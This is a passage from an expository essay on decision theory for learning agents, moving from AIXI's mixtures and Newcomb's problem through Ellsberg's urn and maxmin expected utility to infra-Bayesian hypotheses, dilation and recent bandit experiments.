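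The sequence with repeated bits, on which Solomonoff's predictor can fail, corresponds here to a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct rewards goes to zero. The probability that AIXI's own mixture assigns to them never falls below a fixed positive value. Joint AIXI therefore lacks the dominance property that the convergence theorem for predictions depends on.

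The failure requires a sequence of actions that no program can compute, chosen to defeat the predictor. Joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence, so the theorem does not show that the agent behaves badly in practice. The rescaling that helps Solomonoff's predictor also lets this model learn every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does.

They also describe a mixture that avoids the problem. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only the hypothesis's predictions of observations, then updates the weights on observations alone. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. Its update rule is the same as Ortega's corrected posterior.

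### Agents that resemble each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes the opposite view of how actions relate to beliefs. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they deliberately use their own actions as evidence about the rest of the universe. The justification is that the world contains similar agents. If two machines are copies of the same model, or have learned the same solution to the same task, what one does is evidence about the other.

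The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But an agent that expects its twin to match its choice with probability $q$ assigns cooperation a value of $3q$ and defection a value of $5-4q$, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7.

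Unlike in the delusion about the levers, the correlation here can be real. In records of twins playing the game, one twin would tend to cooperate when the other did, even though each made its own choice. In records of the agent with the random draw, lever 1 would not be correlated with environment A.

In the paper, the beliefs of a universal agent of this kind must cover every computable universe and give positive weight to the true one, including the agent itself. Reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that solved the grain-of-truth problem for ordinary agents, make this possible. The agents can then predict each other consistently, and their play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe and itself. A stricter notion, the embedded equilibrium, uses the true similarities between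 the agents.

Simplicity weights also favour universes whose parts resemble each other. A universe with two copies of a thousand-bit program takes little more than a thousand bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about two thousand. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

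However, that is a fact about the prior, not evidence that a particular opponent is similar. An agent in a subjective equilibrium might cooperate forever because it believes its opponent would match a defection, without ever defecting to find out. Its predictions about what actually happens would be accurate, but its belief about what would happen if it defected could be wrong.

### Newcomb's problem

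An agent's choice can be evidence about its twin's choice. It can also be evidence about something already in place, as in a problem devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes, whose contents can no longer change. One is transparent and holds £1,000. The other is opaque and holds £1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, or nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

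| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Savage's theory gives each state one probability, which is the same for every act. In this problem, the act it recommends depends on which of two accurate descriptions of the states is used. If the states are "full" and "empty", taking both boxes is better by exactly £1,000, whatever the probabilities are. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of £990,000 and taking both has an expected value of £11,000.

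Savage requires states to be independent of acts, and each description satisfies only one meaning of that requirement. The agent's choice cannot affect whether the box is full, but it is evidence about it. The accuracy of the predictor is equally probable for either choice, but once the box is closed, the choice determines whether the prediction turns out right. In ordinary problems the two kinds of independence go together, and nobody has to say which is meant. With $U(a,s)$ for the utility of act $a$ in state $s$, the two main repairs are

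$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(a,s),\qquad \text{causal: }\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s).$$

Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory drops the independence assumption and uses the probability of each state given the act. It gives the same answer under both descriptions, and recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. Causal decision theory keeps Savage's formula but allows only states that the agent's choice can't influence, so it uses "full" and "empty" and recommends taking both boxes. Ortega mentions causal decision theory only in passing, but adopts its rule by treating actions as interventions. The weights on A and B, like the contents of the box, don't change when the agent chooses.

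Both repairs face objections. Defenders of taking one box point out that agents who do so usually leave with £1 million. Defenders of taking both boxes answer that those agents would have had £1,000 more if they had taken both. Critics of the evidential theory use cases in which a hidden cause produces both an action and a bad outcome, so that avoiding the action is evidence of a better outcome but does not help bring it about. The theory's defenders reply that the hidden cause works through an inclination, and that an agent that has noticed its inclination learns nothing more about the cause from acting. In the casino example, this reply works when the agent can observe the inclination, but a sequence model that cannot observe it is left with the misleading correlation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites cases by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the causal theory leads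 an agent to make inconsistent choices over time.

The evidential theory also needs probabilities for the agent's own acts, at least enough to define $P(s\mid a)$, and bets can't easily measure these. An agent that pays 0.5 for a unit bet that it will pull lever 1 can pull lever 1 and collect, so the bet changes the behaviour it was meant to predict. Ramsey's and de Finetti's betting method therefore works for beliefs about the environment, but not for the extra beliefs that a self-predicting agent has about its own acts.

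Using a Bayesian input model does not settle which theory is right. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's game thousands of times, with the choice as its action and the money as its observation. A candidate that predicts a million with probability 0.99 after the agent takes one box, and 0.01 after it takes two, will fit the record very well. The Bayes-optimal agent will then take one box. The definition of an environment lets an observation depend on the latest action, even though the predictor filled the box before the agent chose. A designer who favours the causal theory has to include the hidden contents in the model and treat the choice as an intervention on it. The axioms do not determine which model to use.

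### When the environment reads the policy

The input model itself fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. A perfect predictor puts £1 million in one box only if the agent's policy is to leave behind the £1,000 in the other when it sees the million.

Backward planning starts from the last decision. If the agent sees a full box, taking both the box and the £1,000 yields £1,001,000 instead of £1,000,000, so it plans to take both. An agent with this plan never sees a full box and leaves with £1,000. An agent committed to leaving the £1,000 behind gets the £1,000,000.

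The backward recursion fails because the first observation depends on what the agent would do later, in a situation that may never arise. An input model gives the probability of an observation based only on the history and the latest action, so it cannot represent this dependence. The expected-utility formula compares policies under a fixed $P$, but here $P$ changes with the policy.

A designer who compares complete policies in advance can allow for this by using a separate probability $P_\pi$ for each policy $\pi$. In the transparent version, the comparison correctly favours leaving the £1,000. The agent then needs candidates that specify what would happen under every policy. It will only observe the consequences of the policy it follows, so its data can't correct a mistaken belief about the others. Savage's theorem also no longer supports the weights on those candidates, because it gives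 all acts the same probability over states. A designer might therefore decline to put a single probability on the candidates, which is how the infra-Bayesian treatment of Newcomb's problem begins.

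## Should the uncertainty be a set of probabilities instead of one?

An agent that cannot settle on one probability can keep several. Decision theorists call a set of probability distributions a credal set if it includes its limits and every average of its members. The cautious bettor who buys a unit bet on lever 1 for at most 0.4 and sells one for at least 0.6 has such a set, because those prices correspond to the full range of weights on A from 0.3 to 0.7.

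### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known reason for using a set of probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and four bets offer the same prize.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
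| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 requires red to be more probable than black. Red or yellow is then more probable than black or yellow, which makes bet 3 better than bet 4.

The axiom that fails is R3, under which a consequence that two acts share makes no difference to the choice between them. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing on yellow. Changing both to pay the prize on yellow turns them into bets 3 and 4, so under R3 the preference should not reverse. Ellsberg (1961) argues in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people do not wish to conform to the axioms in such cases, and that their choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule.

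Howard Raiffa proposed a coin toss in reply the same year. If a fair coin decides whether to bet on black or yellow, the chance of winning is exactly 1/3 regardless of how many of the 60 balls are each colour, which is as good as betting on red. This works for anyone who can bet on either colour. But an agent at lever 1 gains only if the lever pays, and it can't bet on a loss, so a coin toss can't remove its uncertainty.

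Ortega also distinguishes risk, where the agent knows the odds, from ambiguity, where it doesn't. He models ambiguity as randomness in which belief the agent holds, with one exact probability for each belief, so his biased-coin example contains no set of probabilities. The example also conflicts with the behavior seen in Ellsberg's urn problem, because ambiguity raises the agent's expected payoff in Ortega's calculation, while Ellsberg's subjects avoid ambiguity.

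### Giving up completeness or independence

The economist Truman Bewley dropped the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. His agent has a set of priors and prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Otherwise neither option ranks above the other.

This leaves open what the agent does when it must choose, and careless choices can leave it worse off. Suppose an agent holds a ticket for one pull of lever 2, worth 0.50, and swaps it for a ticket on lever 1, worth between 0.40 and 0.60. It then pays a fee of 0.05 to swap back. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it ends up with the ticket it started with, minus the fee. Under Bewley's remedy, inertia, the agent keeps what it has unless an alternative is better under every prior. An agent facing its first pull has no status quo, so its designer would have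 to supply one.

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, kept completeness and weakened independence instead. They use acts of Anscombe and Aumann's kind, which assign a lottery to each state. Their agent ranks all acts transitively, its preferences are continuous, and it likes an act at least as well as another that is no better in any state. Two further axioms replace independence:

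- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two acts with the same *constant* act, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as well as either.

An agent that obeys these axioms ranks each act $f$ by its lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set $C$ of priors:

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP.$$

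Gilboa and Schmeidler add that the set is unique if the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

Bets on lever 1 show why full independence must be dropped. If the chance of winning can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a unit bet on a win has a guaranteed value of 0.4, and so does a unit bet on a loss. An even mixture of the two pays off with probability 1/2 whatever the lever does, so it is worth 0.5. Independence would require the agent to be indifferent between the mixture and either bet. Mixing a bet with a constant act provides no such hedge, so the weaker axiom requires independence only for mixtures with constant acts.

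The same rule yields the common choices at Ellsberg's urn, which are red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The guaranteed chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black in the first choice, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow" in the second.

With a weight on A between 0.3 and 0.7 and a single pull, the rules disagree about the two levers:

| Rule | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Choice |
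|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.50 | Lever 2 |
| Highest expected payoff | 0.60 | 0.50 | Lever 1 |
| Bewley's rule | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.50 | Neither ranks above the other |

The cautious agent behaves here like a Bayesian with a weight of 0.3 on A, because every plan that uses lever 1 does worst at that weight. With up to four pulls, it gets its best guarantee by staying on lever 2. With five, it still explores, starting on lever 1 because what it might learn there is worth the risk even at that weight.

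However, no single prior reproduces the agent's bets, because a Bayesian who pays at most 0.4 for a bet on a win would pay up to 0.6 for a bet on a loss, and this agent would not. The theorem also has the same problem as Savage's, since the agent still has to rank impossible acts.

### Optimistic agents

Sunehag and Hutter use sets of probabilities for the opposite purpose. They argue that caution suits an agent that only predicts, but that an acting agent must take risks to gather the experience it needs.

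Sunehag and Hutter change the conditions on contracts accordingly. The agent either accepts or rejects each contract, but never both. If it rejects one side of a contract, it must accept the reverse, but it may accept both sides. It also rejects every sure loss and any positive combination of rejected contracts. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent has a set of probabilities and accepts a contract whenever the expected reward is positive under at least one of them. Swapping acceptance and rejection in the conditions gives a pessimist, who requires a favourable expectation under all of them.

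If the chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6, the optimist would pay nearly 0.6 for a bet on a win and nearly 0.6 for a bet on a loss. A bookmaker who sold it both bets would be certain to profit. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent makes one decision at a time and learns an outcome only by accepting the bet.

In each cycle, the optimistic agent finds the policy and candidate environment that together give the highest return, then takes that policy's first action. It doesn't explore just to gain knowledge. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, it chooses the second, even though the first is more uncertain. But it would choose an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over either, because that option has the highest possible return.

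Sunehag and Hutter's agent starts with a finite set of $n$ candidate stochastic environments that includes the true one. It drops a candidate once the probability that candidate assigns to the observations falls to a fraction $z$ of the highest probability assigned by any candidate. With probability at least $1-z(n-1)$, the agent's expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best still available.

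In the two-lever example with $z=0.01$, the optimistic agent pulls lever 1 until its losses outnumber its wins by five. If A is true, it ever abandons lever 1 with probability at most 1/243, while the Bayesian agent that plans two pulls ahead does so with probability 1/3. If B is true, the optimistic agent needs about ten pulls to find out and loses 2.5 on average over those pulls.

For deterministic environments, they also bound the number of cycles in which the agent falls short of the best value by more than $\varepsilon$. If each reward counts for $\gamma$ times the one before, the bound is

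$$(n-1)\,\frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each false candidate can cause at most about 46 such cycles. This bound becomes useless when the list of candidates is long. If an observation consists of 20 fixed binary features, there are over a million candidates and the bound is about 48 million cycles. Sunehag and Hutter therefore build environments from "laws", each of which predicts only some features. Forty laws are enough in this example, one for each value of each feature, and refuting a law removes half the environments. The bound falls to about 920 cycles.

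They extend the approach to several priors, and suggest that a designer who can't choose one universal machine might use a handful of natural ones. The guarantee then requires each prior to assign every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. From some time on, at least one prior must also predict a value at least as high as the agent could really achieve.

None of this protects the agent from traps. If lever 3 yields 1 on every pull in environment C but ends all payoffs in D, the optimist pulls it immediately. Sunehag and Hutter suggest first ruling out every action that leads to disaster in some candidate environment, then being optimistic about the rest. That would save the agent in D but keep it from using the better lever in C. If every available action leads to disaster in some candidate environment, the agent has no actions left to choose from.

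### Hypotheses that leave something open

So far, every member of the set has been a complete description of the environment. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor), each *hypothesis* is itself a set of environments, so it can fix some features of the environment and leave the others open. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example "every other bit is a 0", which places no constraint on the bits in between. It evaluates each policy by its worst result in any environment the hypothesis allows, and gives the name Murphy to whatever picks that environment.

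Using a set of probabilities is meant to address misspecification. An agent too small to describe the world exactly may still have a true partial description of it. For example, in the sequence that can defeat Solomonoff's predictor, every second bit repeats the one before, so a hypothesis that specifies only this repetition is true.

Partial hypotheses would also help the agent that switched forever between levers 1 and 2, earning 0.4 per pull, and never tried lever 3, which paid 0.45. Suppose its hypotheses are "lever 1 pays with a chance of at least 0.6", "lever 2 pays with a chance of at least 0.6" and "lever 3 pays with a chance of 0.45". Each covers only one lever, so the third is true however levers 1 and 2 pay. An agent that can learn which hypotheses are true will therefore come to earn at least about 0.45 per pull.

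Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, set out a theory of this kind of learning. In each round the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=T\,\max_x\,\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big],$$

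where $h^*(x)$ is the set that the true hypothesis allows for arm $x$. The first term is what someone who knew the hypothesis could guarantee. For certain classes of hypotheses with linear structure, there are learners whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so four times as many rounds halve the average shortfall.

This is one answer to the complaint that worst-case reasoning is too timid. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If lever 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6, and the list includes a hypothesis that says so, the agent cannot keep pulling a lever that pays with probability 0.5. This protection depends on which hypotheses are on the list. If the only true one does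 not constrain lever 1's payout, the theorem allows the agent to ignore lever 1 forever.

Appel and Kosoy still assume a weaker form of realizability, that at least one of the constraints is true. They compare the agent with the guaranteed value rather than with the best policy in hindsight because, under that stricter standard, regret that grows exponentially with episode length can be unavoidable.

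Their algorithms ignore computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first fast learner with regret of about $\sqrt T$, for a special case in which arms and outcomes are points in a ball and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. It also shows that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so a fast learner for any of them would imply fast algorithms for many problems believed to have none.

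A simpler learner in the same paper has regret of about $T^{2/3}$. It plays one arm for a block of rounds, averages the outcomes, and expands what it considers possible if the average doesn't fit. It then picks the arm with the best worst case among those possibilities. Because it starts by considering few possibilities, the worst cases look better than they are, which leads it to try arms it doesn't yet understand. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but it assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

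### Choices that conflict over time

A Bayesian can object that worst-case planners don't stick to their plans. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example themselves. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says, but if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

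| Plan | In COPY | In REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Name the side the coin shows | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the agent can't randomise, no plan does better than always saying "tails". If the coin then shows heads, conditioning rules out neither environment, because heads had a probability of 1/2 in both. Either answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

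The infra-Bayesian update removes the conflict by keeping track of what the agent would have earned if the coin had shown tails. Each environment $\mu$ in the set has a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and a payoff $f$ is worth $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$ in that environment. After an observation, the agent multiplies $\lambda$ by the observation's probability under $\mu$, conditions $\mu$ on the observation, and adds to $b$ the expected payoff from the branches now ruled out. The agent then rescales the whole set.

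After heads, both scales are 1/2, and the offsets are 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails". With only one environment in the set, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

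The repair works, but it gives up the principle that payoffs in branches that did not occur no longer affect the agent's preferences. Many people find this principle obvious, and the argument from consistent plans to Bayes' rule depends on it. Here those payoffs decide the choice, and the agent has to know what it would have done after tails.

### Evidence that widens the set

New evidence can also make a credal set less precise. Suppose an assistant pulls both levers once, out of the agent's sight, and reports only whether the results match. Lever 2 wins with probability exactly 1/2. Lever 1 wins with some chance $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, independently of lever 2.

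If the results match, lever 2 won with probability

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,p}{\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=p,$$

and if they differ, it won with probability $1-p$. Either way, the agent's probability for a win on lever 2 spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6. Statisticians call this dilation.

A cautious agent that conditions every prior in this way can be led into a certain loss. Before the report, it buys a unit bet on lever 2 for 0.49. After either report, the bet's guaranteed value is only 0.4, so the agent sells it back for 0.41 and loses 0.08. If it already held the bet and foresaw the sale, it would pay up to 0.09 not to hear the report. A Bayesian never pays to avoid free information that it can use as it likes.

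Defenders of credal sets reply that the wider range is accurate, because the report ties lever 2's result to something the agent knows little about. That is a fair description of the belief, but it doesn't justify the trade, which the infra-Bayesian update prevents. Suppose the agent plans to keep the bet and hears that the results match. Keeping the bet is worth $\tfrac12 p$ in this branch, plus an offset of $\tfrac12(1-p)$ for the other branch, so its value is 0.5 whatever $p$ is. Selling for 0.41 is worth 0.205 plus the same offset, a total that can be as low as 0.405, so the agent keeps the bet.

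### Predictors, and an experiment

Worst-case reasoning can also represent an environment that responds to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis contains one environment where the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and another where it expected the agent to take both. If the agent contradicts the forecast in either environment, the agent receives an enormous reward there, which Diffractor and Vanessa call Nirvana.

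An agent that takes one box gets £1,000,000 in the first environment and Nirvana in the second, so its worst case is £1,000,000. An agent that takes both boxes gets Nirvana in the first and £1,000 in the second, so its worst case is £1,000. Taking one box has the better worst case, so the agent does that. Murphy never chooses an environment with a wrong forecast, so the agent's policy determines which environment it faces.

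Diffractor and Vanessa admit that the trick needs to be modified. In the version with transparent boxes, for example, an agent that finds the box empty never gets the chance to contradict a forecast of what it would do if the box were full.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. They first checked it on four ordinary two-armed problems. With all its uncertainty in a single mixture, it matched a Bayesian agent exactly.

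They then tested a problem in which an unknown mechanism resets the chances of reward before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it at least a 0.4 chance of reward on each pull. Its chance is at most 0.3 below the better arm's, whereas always pulling arm 1 can leave an agent 0.5 below. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

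In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy they tried. But they had given it the payoffs, the accuracy and the way predictions depend on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same information would do as well, whether or not it used sets of probabilities.

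The most informative experiment used a two-armed bandit. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents assigned a risky world a prior probability of 0.99 or 0.01, and either took the action with the highest expected reward for the next pull or used Thompson sampling.

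| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian's prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
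| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution prevented the disasters that agents with a badly wrong prior suffered, but a Bayesian agent with the right prior did equally well. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

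The comparison omits the Bayesian agent a sensible designer would probably build. The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull. The better arm then gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian who knows which arm is better avoids it once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4 per cent. An even prior puts that probability at 50 per cent, so it would have been cautious enough. The experiment shows the danger of confidently assuming safety, but provides little evidence that avoiding that danger requires a set of probabilities.

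All these problems are tiny, with two actions, a handful of outcomes and no changing state. Aryal and colleagues leave larger hypothesis classes and decisions over several steps to future work. Their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

### Where the set comes from

A designer who can't defend a weight of exactly 1/2 on A may find it no easier to defend limits of exactly 0.3 and 0.7. The limits strongly affect a cautious agent's choice. With one pull, the agent refuses lever 1 if the set runs from 0.49 to 0.99, although lever 1 is better under nearly every weight in that set, but accepts it if the set runs from 0.51 to 0.52.

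Making the set as wide as possible doesn't solve the problem. If the set contains every weight on A strictly between 0 and 1, it still does after a hundred wins in a row, because however many wins there are, some prior weights are small enough to stay near zero. An agent that starts out completely ignorant in this way learns nothing about which environment it is in.

Sometimes the problem determines the limits of the set. In Ellsberg's urn, the known ball counts put the probability of drawing black between 0 and 2/3, and an engineer may know a component's tolerances without knowing how its errors are distributed. In these cases, a set describes the information more accurately than any single prior. We can't use Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem to identify such cases, because it derives the set from the agent's choices, and a narrow set may reflect either the agent's good information or its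 bold temperament.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find a credal set already present in Solomonoff's mixture. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Researchers often interpret this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that interpretation and propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The credal set then contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the mixture does.

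Suppose the mixture gives 1/4 to a first bit of 0, 1/4 to a first bit of 1, and leaves 1/2 unassigned. The chance of a 1 can then be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. To value a payoff $f\ge 0$ without choosing a distribution, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which adds up the mixture's probability $\nu$ that the payoff reaches each level $b$:

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

If a 0 has a payoff of 1 and a 1 has a payoff of 2, the payoff is certain to be at least 1 and has a probability of 1/4 of reaching each level between 1 and 2. The integral is therefore 1.25. This equals the lowest expected payoff in the credal set, which comes from assigning all the missing probability to 0. The two values always agree for these mixtures, so the Choquet integral is equivalent to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule here. If the missing probability of 1/2 meant death with no payoff, the value would be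 0.75.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's usual value is already a Choquet integral when rewards are never negative and can be zero. The worst thing that can follow a missing prediction is then an endless run of zeros, which has the same value as death. With other rewards, the agent's decision can depend on whether a missing prediction is interpreted as death or as ignorance. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, starting at 1/2. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3 if the end is interpreted as death. If it is interpreted as ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, always taking the risky action is worth 4/3, so the "pessimistic" agent takes the risk.

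The Choquet integral also lets a program approximate the value of a policy from below for a broad class of utility functions. This isn't generally possible under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter note that this doesn't directly improve known methods of approximating AIXI. They also concede that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a designer might instead look for a principled way to rescale the mixture into a single probability distribution.
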